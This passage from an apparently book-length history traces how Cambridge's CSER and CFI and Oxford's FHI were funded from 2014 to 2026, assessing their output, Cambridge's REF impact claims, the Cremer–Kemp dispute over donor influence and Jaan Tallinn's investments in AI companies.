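CFI first needed to find an executive director who could start in October 2016, when it was due to open. Research posts would probably begin in April 2017, sixteen months after the announcement. FHI and CSER were hiring sooner with their other grants, and Ó hÉigeartaigh pointed interested readers to those vacancies and to MIRI's.

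### What the Trust wanted and what AI donors wanted

In British universities, "impact" usually means the effect of research outside academia, such as on laws, companies or patients. Marshall listed claims of impact among the common faults of unsuccessful applications, and the officer's notes add that the Trust had "no interest in this agenda". The Trust also left policy-driven research to the government and would not fund "advocacy" projects. Marshall was speaking about the Trust's grants in general, more than a year before the competition.

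The Trust's criteria in its 2024 report are much the same. Research should be original, lead to further research, interest people in other fields, and have a sound design and a suitable team, but applicants do not have to show that it will make anyone safer. The Trust particularly welcomes applicants who follow their own curiosity and take appropriate risks.

People who gave money because they feared AI wanted it to have a practical effect. FLI, for instance, had asked its reviewers to judge the expected benefit per dollar. The Leverhulme Trust could consider its £10 million well spent if CFI founded a flourishing academic field, even if that field had no effect on how companies built AI, whereas Tallinn would probably have been disappointed with that result.

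The applicants described CFI differently to different audiences. The Trust's newsletter presented it as a new field of research. On FLI's website, whose readers included many people worried about AI, Ó hÉigeartaigh put safety first and said the grant would help make the subject a lasting career. Price told the Wall Street Journal, in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics a New Focus at Cambridge University* (2015), that a major focus would be a "value alignment program", in which programmers and ethicists would try to write code to govern AI's behaviour. In a later newsletter article, he wrote that the centre had "a clear practical goal", to help humanity make the best of AI's opportunities.

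These descriptions are compatible. The Trust had no reason to object to a practical goal, since it had asked for topics that mattered to society and one of the other winners was working on climate change. Marshall meant that promises of impact would not help an application. The bar on advocacy was a more serious limit, because researchers could study autonomous weapons with the Trust's money, but a campaign to ban them would probably have broken its usual rules.

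The Trust had no known view about which questions in AI mattered most, but its competition may have affected which ones CFI chose. A proposal had to appeal to a panel at Cambridge, then to reviewers and finally to the trustees, few of whom were likely to be experts on superintelligence. A wider remit gave more of them a reason to support it. The university's press release described CFI as a response to the Trust's call for "bold, disruptive thinking".

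It is hard to know how much the applicants changed their plans to suit the competition. Price had wanted broad boundaries at CSER too, so he might have chosen a similar remit even if the money had come without conditions. Tallinn, who had little interest in near-term risks, would probably have had different hopes for a £10 million gift.

### What ten years of funding was worth

The grant's length was at least as unusual as its size. CSER's first postdocs had a two-year project, and TWCF's first grant lasted three years. A new centre with such short funding has to start looking for its next grant almost as soon as it has hired people, but CFI could spend several years on research first.

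Ó hÉigeartaigh thought this was one of the most important things about the award. He hoped it would turn research on the future of AI into a long-term field in which the most talented people could expect lasting careers. This was optimistic, since the grant would mostly pay for fixed-term postdocs. A lasting career usually needs a permanent post, which the universities would have to pay for themselves. Someone who joined CFI eight years into the grant could also count on only two more years of the Trust's money.

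Cambridge had taken on ten years of obligations. If CFI's terms were like those of 2018, the university had to provide offices, administration and a good deal of its professors' time, and received no overheads in return. It also had to replace the centre's director when necessary. Huw Price retired from his chair in 2020 and stepped down as academic director in October 2021, halfway through the grant, according to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Huw Price*.

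The grant was still a very good deal for CSER's founders. In April 2014 they could not afford even one postdoc, and twenty months later they had money for about ten. In return, they accepted a broader subject and some strict rules about costs. The known conditions left CFI free to choose which questions about AI to study first and to reach its own conclusions. The most troublesome condition was probably the end date, because Price and his colleagues had to find other funding for the centre by about 2026.

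## 2016 to 2021: What the money produced and how CSER replaced it

CFI could count on the Leverhulme Trust's money until about 2026, but CSER's largest grant ended in September 2018. CSER therefore had three years to hire a team, publish some research and persuade other funders to take over. Hiring took up much of the first year.

### CSER's first papers

Avin and Liu arrived in the autumn of 2015, and most of the other postdocs in 2016. *Existential Risk*, a document that the University of Cambridge submitted to the 2021 Research Excellence Framework (REF), records that Catherine Rhodes, who later ran the centre, started in January 2016, Simon Beard in April and Adrian Currie in June. CSER later said on its website that it had a full-time team of fourteen.

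In December 2016, four years after its launch, CSER had no published research on its website, though several papers were in peer review. The first papers came out in 2017, including one by Liu and Price on whether people can assign probabilities to their own choices while still deciding. Output rose in 2018. In the spring of 2019, CSER told its management board that in five months it had published a book, seven papers and a special issue of a journal.

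The subjects varied widely. One paper reviewed the case for awarding research grants by lottery, and another examined what exactly is unfair about being born to badly off parents. Ellen Quigley, a new postdoc, had written a report on business school rankings, and the Financial Times announced a complete review of its ranking method four days after she presented it. CSER counted this as a success. But two dozen business leaders had also signed a letter on the subject, and four days is very little time for a report to persuade a newspaper to change its method, so hers was probably one of several influences.

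| Year | Spending | Staff and output |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Not known | Most of the first postdocs arrive; no papers on the website |
| 2017 | About £750,000 (budget) | First papers |
| 2017–18 | £789,000 | More papers; report on malicious uses of AI |
| 2018–19 | £801,000 | Seven papers, a book and a special issue in five months |
| 2019–20 | £854,000 | Several new researchers; £1.1 million planned |
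| 2020–21 | About £1.3 million | 23 researchers and 6 support staff in mid-2021 |

CSER supplied the spending figures to a donor who compared charities every year. The donor printed the last figure as dollars, but it was probably in pounds, because the donor also printed the £854,000 as dollars. The pandemic may explain why CSER spent so much less in 2019–20 than it had planned.

If the last row is right, CSER was spending about £45,000 for each person on its team page, less than the bare cost of a researcher at FHI in 2014. Other employers paid for some of these people. For example, Cambridge's business school shared the cost of Quigley's post, and Jess Whittlestone, who worked on AI policy, was also a postdoc at CFI.

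### What donors' advisers thought of the output

The donor who collected these figures writes under a pseudonym and has published the comparisons on the Effective Altruism Forum and LessWrong, two discussion sites popular with people worried about AI. The donor read each organisation's papers from the past year and compared them with its budget, roughly as a stock analyst compares companies. The donor mostly ignored conferences, press coverage and advice to governments, because an outsider cannot easily tell what they achieve, and also doubted that lobbying governments about AI would do any good.

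This suited MIRI, which published mathematics about AI, much better than CSER, which studied several risks and put a lot of effort into meeting policymakers. In 2016 the donor was disappointed that CSER had produced nothing public over several years, and encouraged it to post papers before peer review. CSER got some credit for helping to win the £10 million for CFI, but the donor wondered whether, if CSER had trouble hiring, a second centre in the same city would too.

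Ó hÉigeartaigh answered the criticism a year later. He wrote that CSER's first researcher had arrived in the autumn of 2015, so it had been doing research for at most a year at the time of the 2016 review. A new postdoc in an unfamiliar field, he argued, can hardly get a paper through peer review that quickly. Before that autumn he had been CSER's only employee, working part-time, and he thought it should not be counted as a research organisation for that period.

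He was right about the dates, and they explain the empty website. They also show how long Tallinn's gift took to produce research. A donor who read about CSER in November 2012 had to wait about five years for a steady supply of papers. When the 2018 review noted that output had risen, Ó hÉigeartaigh replied that 2018 was a better guide to CSER's normal rate and that 2019 would be higher. He added that he had spent much of his own time in 2016 and 2017 getting CFI started. CSER was therefore contributing staff time to the launch of another centre, which a count of CSER's papers would not show.

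CSER's output was harder to defend when compared with that of smaller groups. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a tiny American organisation that covered a similar range of subjects, spent about $117,000 in 2017, roughly an eighth of CSER's budget, and published a great deal. A separate count of citations from 2016 to 2020 ranked CSER third for non-technical work on AI safety, behind FHI and GCRI. The donor estimated that slightly less than half of CSER's budget went on AI, so a fair ratio between the two budgets is nearer four to one, which is still a large difference. In 2016 and 2017, the donor gave to GCRI but not to CSER.

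By 2018 the main complaint had changed from the amount of research to its range, which the donor thought might make CSER less effective. Sempere (2021) quantified the same worry in *Shallow evaluations of longtermist organizations*. He judged organisations as a longtermist, someone who gives great moral weight to people who may live in the far future. He skimmed the past work of everyone on CSER's team page and counted about 5 researchers working on what he considered valuable, 4 he was unsure about and 14 he called "unaligned or unproductive".

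Those numbers are weak evidence about the quality of the research, because Sempere put a productive expert on volcanoes or food supplies in the same group as someone who published nothing. He called the section an "unmitigated inside view" and reported commenters' objection that it was almost unfairly subjective. Still, his assessment reflected the wide range of subjects CSER had taken on from the start, partly because Rees wanted it to. A donor who cared mainly about AI was now paying for a good deal of other work. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, whose second grant covered pandemics and biodiversity loss, had no reason to be disappointed by the same staff list.

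### Cambridge's case for CSER's impact

British universities had to show the REF's assessors, in short case studies, that their research had affected the world outside academia. This impact made up a quarter of each subject's score in 2021. Because the results help decide how much public money a university gets, universities have good reason to describe their impact as strongly as the evidence allows, and perhaps to overstate it slightly. Elsewhere in the same submission, University of Cambridge staff described CSER and CFI as among the world's leading centres on their subjects.

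In CSER's case study, Cambridge listed twelve pieces of supporting evidence, six of them testimonials. The published document does not include the text of the testimonials, so readers have to rely on Cambridge's account of them. The table sets out the main claims.

| Claim | Evidence Cambridge listed | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|
| CSER influenced FLI | Testimonial from FLI's president | Very little |
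| CSER created a parliamentary group on future generations | Testimonial from the group's coordinator | The group exists, and a CSER-supervised paper had recommended it |
| CSER's work led to a draft Future Generations Bill | Testimonial from the group's co-chair | The bill's text, against the paper's recommendations |
| Governments used the report on malicious AI | Two official reports | The citations |
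| OpenAI delayed a release in line with that report | Testimonial from another organisation | The delay, but not the reason |
| CSER had "a significant influence" on EU policy on AI | A copy of CSER's own advice | That CSER gave the advice |

The FLI testimonial is the least independent of these, because Tallinn had helped found both organisations and FLI had recommended a grant to CSER.

*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) is the best documented of CSER's achievements. It came out of a workshop that CSER and FHI organised together, and it dealt with how criminals, governments and others might use AI for hacking, physical attacks and propaganda. A House of Lords committee cited it, as did a report from a programme led by American security agencies. Cambridge called it CSER's research output, but FHI staff and people from several other organisations wrote it too. The donor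 who compared charities thought it a good introduction for policymakers, but noticed that it hardly touched on existential risk. (Cambridge also stated that all six works behind the case study had passed peer review, although it listed this one as a preprint.)

The report recommended more care in publishing AI research that others could misuse. Early in 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, then released it later that year. Cambridge wrote that OpenAI had withheld the model "in accordance with the CSER recommendation", which is literally true but doesn't establish whether the recommendation made any difference. The supporting testimonial came not from OpenAI but from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and charities that later worked with CSER on rules for publication. OpenAI staff also helped write the report, so some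 people at the company already held this view. The joint report may have helped them win the argument inside OpenAI, but it is hard to separate CSER's influence from theirs.

Cambridge called the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations one of CSER's "most tangible" results. Such groups are informal and cannot make law. Members of both houses of Parliament join them out of interest in a subject. Natalie Jones, then a doctoral student affiliated with CSER, co-wrote a 2018 paper that recommended setting one up. According to the case study, CSER researchers then created the group with MPs and peers, and CSER hosted its secretariat for the first year.

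In its spring 2019 report, however, CSER had credited the group to "Cambridge students mentored by CSER researchers". Both accounts can be true if the students were affiliates like Jones. But the earlier one gives CSER's paid staff a smaller role, and CSER wrote it when no public funding depended on the wording.

The group's effect on policy was also modest at first. Sempere reported that its own staff emphasised that they had not yet changed government policy. They had recruited 75 parliamentarians as members and successfully lobbied the House of Lords for a one-year committee on how Britain prepares for future risks. The group spent only about $40,000 in 2020, on one full-time employee. Sempere thought the work promising, although the group's closeness to CSER made him hesitate.

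The claim about the Vatican has a different problem, because none of the research grants can have paid for Partha Dasgupta's work there. In May 2014 he helped to organise a Vatican workshop on the environment, and afterwards he urged the Pope to speak about climate change. Cambridge links the workshop, through a report, to the Pope's 2015 encyclical on the subject. Dasgupta may well have had some influence, but he had been at Cambridge for decades, and at the time of the workshop CSER had Tallinn's seed money, a part-time manager and no researchers.

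The submission covered philosophy and the history of science as well as the two centres. University of Cambridge staff announced that more than half of it had received the top rating of 4*. The REF does not publish marks for single case studies, so the mark for CSER's is unknown.

### How CFI's research changed

In 2015 CFI's founders had mainly talked about value alignment, autonomous weapons and different kinds of intelligence. After the centre opened, Price described ten projects, most with at least one postdoc. Some were technical, such as aligning AI with human values or making machine learning fair and easier to interpret. Others were in the humanities and social sciences, including one on democracy and one on the stories people tell about AI.

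CFI, which now abbreviates its name to LCFI, later grouped its work into five programmes. LCFI lists them as follows:

- Kinds of Intelligence, which compares machines with humans and other animals;
- Futures and Responsibility, on making AI safe and beneficial over the long term;
- Narratives and Justice, on how culture affects AI and what this means for diversity and social justice;
- Trust and Society, on fairness, accountability and democracy;
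- Innovation and Praxis, on practical methods for beneficial AI and on AI in creative work.

Kinds of intelligence remained a heading, but value alignment no longer was. Some of the research on autonomous weapons moved to a different discipline. LCFI's *AI: Narratives and Justice* includes a project on how drones work as "an imaginary of society", meaning roughly what people's ideas about drones reveal about the society that uses them. The same programme has covered the history of AI, feminist and queer approaches to AI, and AI's part in racial injustice. The University of Cambridge's fundraising page, *The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence*, still lists automated warfare among the centre's subjects, alongside feminist AI and "AI-amplified injustice".

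The Templeton World Charity Foundation and the AI company DeepMind jointly funded the Global AI Narratives project. The grant table in REF's *AI narratives* includes £175,000 from DeepMind and £20,000 from the Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder. I-Connect007's *Cambridge Awarded €1.9M to Stop AI Undermining 'Core Human Values'* describes a later, much larger grant for CFI to work with the AI industry on design principles that prevent discrimination. That grant was about a sixth the size of the Leverhulme grant and covered one part of CFI's work.

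But the narratives project was already one of the ten on Price's list, so the extra money probably helped an existing interest grow. The Leverhulme Trust's own grant gave CFI no reason to favour either narratives or safety.

Staff seem to have mattered more. Each of the ten projects had an academic leader, so CFI's subjects depended on who was willing to lead one. In Cambridge, where the centre had developed with help from a humanities institute, many of these people were philosophers, literary scholars and historians. The researchers best placed to work on value alignment were mostly at the partner universities and could do that work at other institutions. Bostrom had FHI, and Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in August 2016, two months before CFI opened, with more than $5 million from Open Philanthropy, the Leverhulme Trust and others.

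The subject was also changing. When Price and Ó hÉigeartaigh wrote their bid, they were thinking mostly of future harms. A few years later, companies and public bodies were using algorithms to help decide who got jobs, insurance and medical treatment, and CFI's researchers could study biased software already in use. One of their examples is Google's photo software, which labelled some pictures of Black people as gorillas. Any centre with a broad remit would probably have moved some way in this direction.

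The change is also partly one of labels. CFI's other four programmes alone would suggest that it had given up long-term work, but this work continued in AI: Futures and Responsibility, a joint programme with CSER that Ó hÉigeartaigh took over in 2019. The programme has staff from both centres and studies how AI could have extreme or long-lasting effects and what to do about them.

Cambridge's claims for CFI's impact come mostly from the practical side of its work. The University of Cambridge's *Artificial intelligence governance, ethics and foresight* states that CFI's research led the British government to include AI in the remit of its new Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation. The evidence is better than for most of CSER's claims, because it is a clear statement from Cora Govett, a senior civil servant whose team was setting up the centre. She credited CFI, and its executive director Stephen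 Cave in particular, with "critical help" in showing that the centre was needed, and wrote that Cave had heavily shaped its early work. That is slightly different from deciding its remit.

Cambridge also attributed CFI's success to its "research and lobbying", an odd claim for a centre whose main funder would not pay for advocacy. The summary of CFI's case study in the REF database contains almost the same sentence as CSER's, including the reference to lobbying, so the wording probably reflects how Cambridge prepared its submission more than what CFI's staff did. The staff could also use other funders' money to advise officials.

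If the Leverhulme Trust reviewed CFI halfway through the grant, as its later rules required, neither of them seems to have published the result.

### Refinancing CSER for 2019 to 2024

The first Templeton grant averaged about £600,000 a year over three years, or three quarters of what CSER spent in 2017–18. In late 2017 CSER was telling potential donors that it would need new money to survive beyond 2019. By the end of 2018 it had enough in reserve for about fifteen months.

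The first large part of the replacement money came from within Cambridge, where the Isaac Newton Trust provided £668,145 over five years for salaries, or about £134,000 a year. If other funders matched this pound for pound, which CSER has not confirmed, the total was about £267,000 a year, a third of CSER's spending in 2018–19. The second Templeton grant, from December 2019, added roughly £400,000 a year.

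Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes, in *Fundraising Success*, announced that the new grants and renewals would let CSER continue and expand until 2024. They thanked ten funders by name, without giving sums or saying whose money counted towards the match. Besides the Isaac Newton Trust and the Templeton World Charity Foundation, the list includes:

- three family or environmental foundations: Hauser-Raspe, Blavatnik and Grantham;
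- FLI's fund, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which all support work on existential risk;
- an investment firm, Ahren Innovation Capital, and an individual donor, Luke Ding.

This was a much wider group than the three or four donors of 2014. CSER had come to study a range of subjects, which put off the AI donors but let it approach more funders. The Grantham Foundation, for instance, exists to protect the environment and would have had little reason to support a centre that studied only AI.

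Tallinn still supported CSER indirectly, as the main source of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's money. By June 2022 the fund had given CSER just over $200,000, enough to cover about two months of CSER's spending at the 2019–20 rate. The money was useful, but CSER no longer depended on it.

The directors' jobs changed at the same time. Rhodes became executive director and also led a joint project on biological risks with St Catharine's College. Ó hÉigeartaigh became co-director, with the joint AI programme as his main responsibility.

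Ó hÉigeartaigh and Rhodes wrote that CSER was moving from a "start-up" to "an established part of the landscape". In one sense it was, since five years of salary money from a Cambridge trust showed that people in the university wanted to keep it. But CSER still had no endowment, and most of its researchers were on fixed-term contracts. In 2019 it expected its grants to begin running out in early 2021 and all of them to end by mid-2024, so it would have to raise money again within about five years.

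### Why use a charity outside the university?

The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) is an American charity that supports university research groups, often by paying for things on their behalf. CSER has not published how much it received from BERI or whether the help came as cash.

A centre at Cambridge has to follow the university's rules on hiring, pay and purchasing when it spends gifts made to the university. If CSER needs a research assistant for two months, or an editor who lives abroad, the university may require a job description, an advertisement and a formal appointment, which could take longer than the project itself. An outside charity can sign a contract within days, keep a researcher on between grants, and avoid some of the university's charges.

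FHI's supporters had the same idea and set up a separate Future of Humanity Foundation. Sempere thought it might become a good place to donate in the long run, but that its short-run value would depend on what FHI's staff did with "money unaccountable to Oxford University".

That phrase describes both the attraction of the arrangement and the main objection to it. University rules are slow partly because they make managers advertise jobs, compare candidates and account for what they spend. A charity that hires a contractor for a research centre can set its own rules on hiring and spending, and may be more willing to listen to its funders.

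## The dispute since 2021 over whether donors shaped the research

The most detailed criticism of the field's donors came from inside the institutes. In December 2021 Carla Zoe Cremer of FHI and Luke Kemp of CSER published *Democratising Risk*, a long paper on how researchers define and study existential risk. The paper mostly discussed ideas, but it also looked at who was funding the field and what those funders believed.

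### The case against the donors

Cremer and Kemp thought one set of ideas, which they called the techno-utopian approach, had dominated the field since Bostrom's first papers. They found three beliefs in it: that people should explore ways of becoming more than human, that more happy lives make a better world, and that effects on the distant future can outweigh the needs of people alive today. Under Bostrom's original definition, a permanent failure to develop advanced technology is an existential catastrophe, so a world in which people lived fairly and sustainably for a billion years without major technological progress would fall into the same category as extinction in a nuclear war.

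These beliefs can affect which questions researchers ask. Cremer and Kemp complained that the field often put AI ahead of climate change because nobody can yet rule out the imagined ways AI might kill everyone, even though there is far more data on climate. They also found that researchers rarely asked how to stop a dangerous technology and usually advised developing protective technologies first, such as AI that shares human values. Researchers on biological risks were often more willing to call for a halt. Cremer and Kemp suggested this might be because the techno-utopian future needs advanced AI but not experiments that make viruses more dangerous.

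The donors seemed to share this outlook. Most donors on Cremer and Kemp's list had made their money in technology: Musk, Tallinn, the cryptocurrency billionaire Vitalik Buterin, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who set up Open Philanthropy with Cari Tuna. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy had given FHI more than $14 million, almost thirteen times the institute's yearly budget in 2014. Cremer and Kemp added that donors often held advisory positions too.

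Together, these points make a serious argument that donors can shape research without giving orders. People who grew rich from technology pay for research on its dangers. They and the leading researchers tend to believe that humanity's best future depends on much more powerful technology, so researchers concentrate on making AI safe and seldom ask whether anyone should build it. A researcher who disagrees may have to ask the same donors for their next salary. The argument also matters outside universities, because by 2021 a report by the UN Secretary-General had mentioned existential risks and Boris Johnson, then Britain's prime minister, had referred to Toby Ord's work.

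Cremer and Kemp made most of this argument, but they did not document any case of a donor changing or stopping a study. Their evidence about money is mainly a footnote, which they described as an indication of the field's sources of funding, not a full summary. It describes FHI's funding much better than that of the Cambridge centres. For CSER, the footnote names Tallinn and Musk but leaves out the Templeton World Charity Foundation (TWCF), which gave far more than Tallinn's seed gift. It does not mention the Leverhulme Trust.

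Other critics worried more about the harm AI was already doing. A 2023 editorial in Nature was titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) cites it in a discussion of risk in public debate. In the essay *How effective altruists ignored risk* (2023), Cremer called existential risk a field "funded, populated, and driven by EAs" (effective altruists).

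This criticism applies to donors only if they preferred distant risks and the research followed that preference. Tallinn certainly preferred them, since he had called CSER's other subjects "gateway drugs" for AI. But CSER went on to study volcanoes and food supplies, and CFI spent part of the largest AI grant in Cambridge on fairness and racial injustice. The criticism is more convincing for the field as a whole. By the end of 2021, Open Philanthropy had put $196 million into possible risks from AI, about thirteen times the Leverhulme grant, although some of Open Philanthropy's money went to work unrelated to existential risk.

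### The warnings about funders

Cremer described how the paper came to be published in a post called *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*. The final text was version 28. At least about twenty people had reviewed it, and she and Kemp had chosen around half of them because they were likely to be sceptical. Many reviewers disagreed politely and improved the arguments. Others, often senior scholars, tried to prevent publication, largely, Cremer believed, because they feared offending funders. They told her and Kemp privately that criticising central figures in effective altruism could cut off money from sources such as Open Philanthropy.

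The authors lost collaborators, mentors and friends in the process. Cremer said of the scholars' fears about the funders, "We don't know if these concerns are warranted." She thought the fear did damage either way, and reported that people who agreed with the paper had thanked her but asked her not to repeat their names. She wanted the movement to break up its big funding bodies, depend less on technology billionaires, protect whistle-blowers and make funding decisions transparent.

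Several funders replied under the post. One promised that, in their own decisions, such criticism "wouldn't count as a black mark" against the authors or their institutions. Another wrote that whoever had given the warning "didn't speak for Open Philanthropy". The head of EA Funds, a grant-maker within the movement, was interested in paying for critiques of the movement's popular ideas, and a fourth person invited critics to write in for funding.

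These replies make it unlikely that Open Philanthropy had a policy of punishing critics. But they came after publication, when a hostile answer would have proved Cremer's point, and too late to reassure anyone deciding whether to put their name to the paper. A promise about one person's decisions also doesn't cover the many informal judgements that affect a career, such as whom to invite to a workshop or recommend for a post.

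Some readers had a different explanation for the hostile reviews. One thought the paper tried to do too much and often asserted conclusions without arguing for them. This reader complained that it did not properly explain why people favour developing safer technologies first, or how a democratic process could include future generations. The reader also asked whether the threat to funding was "real or imagined", and what trying to prevent publication had actually involved. Cremer's post settles neither question. She did not name the senior scholars or their employers, so there is no way to tell whether the pressure came from CSER, FHI or somewhere else.

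### Four ways in which money could matter

A funder can shape research by writing conditions into an award, choosing which people and topics to support, making researchers afraid to publish, or taking part in an institute's decisions. The evidence for these kinds of influence is uneven.

| | CSER | CFI | FHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written conditions | No known conditions on Tallinn's seed gift; TWCF paid for particular projects | Leverhulme paid for a centre on AI | The Martin School and Amlin paid for particular programmes |
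| Choice of people and topics | A wide range of staff, many outside the AI donors' interests | Academics led the projects; DeepMind helped to pay for one | A donor paid for Dewey's work on AI safety |
| Self-censorship | Warnings to Kemp | No known testimony | Warnings to Cremer |
| A donor's seat | Tallinn as founder and adviser; Musk as adviser | No known seat for the Leverhulme Trust | No known seat for James Martin, who took an interest in the work |

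Written conditions seem to be the least worrying way donors could have influenced the research. The known ones set a subject, a budget or a date, and none required a particular conclusion. Most of the full agreements are private, so a stricter clause could exist, but a funder who wanted agreeable research would hardly need one, because it could support people who already agreed with it.

Readers of Cremer's post argued about whether this is wrong. One asked why an animal rights charity should not favour applicants who care about animals. Another replied that the charity has to keep judging applicants' work after checking that they care, and may gradually begin to reward people who share its more specific conclusions, such as that better treatment of farm animals is the right goal. A donor worried about AI could do the same without noticing, and the papers it funded, taken together, would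 then be lopsided even if each one were honest.

CSER offers surprisingly good evidence that donors did not shape the research. Sempere, who shared the longtermist outlook of many AI donors, valued the work of only a small part of the centre's staff in 2021. If donors with his priorities had been choosing CSER's researchers, he would probably have valued the work of more of them. Donors could still choose between institutes, and the donor who compared charities every year had preferred a smaller American group to CSER.

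FHI was more exposed to donor influence because so much of its later money came from Open Philanthropy. Yet academic grants had also pulled its researchers away from the questions they cared about most. A donor who shared Bostrom's interests could both give him more freedom and make the institute more one-sided. It is very hard to tell whether such a donor influenced the research or only agreed with it, since the papers would be the same either way.

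A change of funder would be a better test of donor influence, if nothing else changed at the same time. CSER's second TWCF grant can't serve as that test, because it came from the same foundation as the first, and Rees is probably the reason it covered a wider range of risks.

Self-censorship leaves even less evidence, because nobody can count the papers that researchers decided not to write, so Cremer's testimony is valuable even without names. It mostly concerns Open Philanthropy and other effective altruist funders, on which FHI depended much more than CSER did. A CSER researcher paid by TWCF had less to fear from those donors, but perhaps more reason to be careful about criticizing religion, given the old quarrel over Templeton money.

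Cremer and Kemp were right that donors sat among CSER's advisers. Tallinn had helped to found the centre, so he could raise a concern with Price or Rees whenever he liked, and both would have known that he had paid for the website. But there is no public record of who argued for what. The subjects that CSER added over the years were mostly ones that interested Tallinn less, so if he pressed for more work on AI, he seems to have had little success.

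### Tallinn as an investor in AI

Tallinn also had a financial interest in AI. He was an early backer and board member of DeepMind, according to Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups*. DeepMind dates from 2010 and Google bought it in 2014, so when Tallinn helped found CSER in 2012, he probably owned part of a company that was trying to build the technology he was warning about.

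He did not invest in every company he advised or met. According to Semafor, he offered to support OpenAI's safety research but in the end put no money in. An earlier, less detailed account in Fortune called him an early backer of the company. He met regularly at OpenAI with Dario Amodei, whom he knew through MIRI.

Amodei left OpenAI at the end of 2020 to start Anthropic with several colleagues, and in 2021 Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million. Accounts differ on who approached whom. Semafor reports that Tallinn got in touch as soon as he heard that Amodei was leaving. According to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026), a Russian retelling of a Forbes article, Amodei approached Tallinn among other possible investors. If Semafor is right, Tallinn was more eager to see the company started than the Forbes.kz account suggests.

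He told Semafor in April 2023 that he invested "to displace money that doesn't care", meaning that founders who took his money would have an investor who worried about safety instead of one who did not. He welcomed Anthropic's focus on safety but had doubts from the beginning, because another competitor could speed up the race. "This is proliferation," he said. He did not take a board seat himself but argued for Luke Muehlhauser, a former head of MIRI who worked at Open Philanthropy, because he wanted someone on the board who shared his worries.

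Tallinn cannot fully claim both that he had influence over Anthropic and that his money did little to speed up AI. If the company could easily have raised the money elsewhere, he did little to speed up AI, but the founders also had little reason to do as he asked. If they needed him, he had some power over them, but he also helped to create a competitor that might not otherwise have existed. A better defence is that the profits could pay for safety research whether or not the founders listened to him, though the research would then depend on the success of the companies it was supposed to examine.

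By 2023 Tallinn himself thought his approach had failed. FLI had just organised an open letter asking AI companies to pause for six months. Musk signed it, but Anthropic and the other laboratories Tallinn had funded did not. Anthropic said it does not sign petitions. Tallinn complained that people in the industry were worried in private but avoided any public step that would address the problem. He still thought Anthropic was much more careful than its competitors, but he was "not sure if anyone should be" developing such systems. He wanted governments to limit the computing power used to train them.

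Those views are awkward for both Cremer and Kemp's argument and Tallinn's. Two of the technology donors in Cremer and Kemp's footnote were now supporting a halt, the kind of measure the pair thought the field had neglected. The halt would presumably have cost Tallinn money. Limiting computing power would be a strange way to promote a company that needs ever more of it, though it might protect established companies from newcomers. Tallinn has since argued on the podcast Manifold that AI might learn to maintain and improve itself and no longer need people, which would also be a strange way to promote an AI company.

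Tallinn still has a conflict of interest. As an investor in Anthropic, he gains when the public trusts it, and he also funds people who study whether companies like it can be trusted. A researcher who hoped for his support might hesitate to write that Anthropic was just as dangerous as its competitors. There is no known case of this at CSER. His investment in Anthropic also came too late to explain the centre's choice of subjects, and by then CSER no longer depended on his money.

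His fortune has grown a great deal since then. Cremer and Kemp called him a "technology millionaire" in 2021, Semafor called him a billionaire in 2023, and Forbes.kz credits Anthropic with making him a billionaire. Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 at $83 a share. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*, valued those two companies' stakes at more than $300 billion at that price, which implies that Anthropic is worth over $1 trillion. A $1 billion holding would therefore be at most about 0.1% of the company.

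Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) is a poor place to look for Tallinn, because American rules require a company going public to name only its directors, anyone selling in the offering, and shareholders with more than 5 per cent of a class of voting shares. An early investor with a few billion dollars' worth of shares could fall far below that threshold. The filing does show how little an outside shareholder can decide. One special share gives the co-founders' company 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, and a separate trust elects most of the directors. Tallinn may have become very rich from Anthropic, but the shares he bought to make it more careful give him almost no formal means of doing so.

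### How good the replies are

Defenders of the institutes can point to work that their donors might have disliked. *Democratising Risk* is the obvious example, since it had the names of FHI and CSER on its first page and attacked the ideas of FHI's director, Bostrom. Cremer and Kemp singled out his discussion of "freedom tags", wearable devices with cameras and microphones that would let the authorities watch everyone to prevent a catastrophe. They also cited a rival way of classifying global risks, proposed by Avin, one of CSER's first researchers, and his colleagues. It starts from the systems that people depend on, such as food or health, and asks how each could fail.

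This shows that dissent was possible, but not that it was easy. Cremer and Kemp published after 28 drafts and against the advice of senior scholars, and they deserve more of the credit than their employers do. Avin's paper is better evidence in one respect, because it was ordinary CSER research that seems to have taken no courage to write.

Having many funders is another defence, and a fairly strong one for CSER. By 2019 it had ten, including an environmental foundation and a trust within Cambridge, and no AI donor could have closed it by leaving. But the ten were not all independent of one another, since at least two, FLI and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, had close ties to Tallinn. The defence is weaker for FHI, which had $14 million from one funder. CFI also had one main funder, the Leverhulme Trust, but the trust had promised its money for ten years and had no known position on AI,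 so the researchers had little reason to worry about its views.

Tallinn's supporters can also point out that the European Research Council and Britain's humanities council both turned CSER down in 2013, and that without private money there might have been no centre to criticise. That is a good reason to be grateful to the donors but a bad argument that they had no influence, because researchers who cannot get public money have fewer places to go if a donor disapproves of their work. The argument also became weaker when the European Research Council funded Bostrom in 2015. By the time Cremer and Kemp made their complaint, the field had received hundreds of millions of dollars, and its main donors could have set some aside for researchers who thought those donors were wrong.

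## 2020 to 2026: What happened as the first grants ran out

FHI had raised more money than either of the Cambridge centres, and it was the only one of the three to close. Oxford shut it on 16 April 2024, with a large part of its biggest grant unspent.

### FHI and the Faculty of Philosophy

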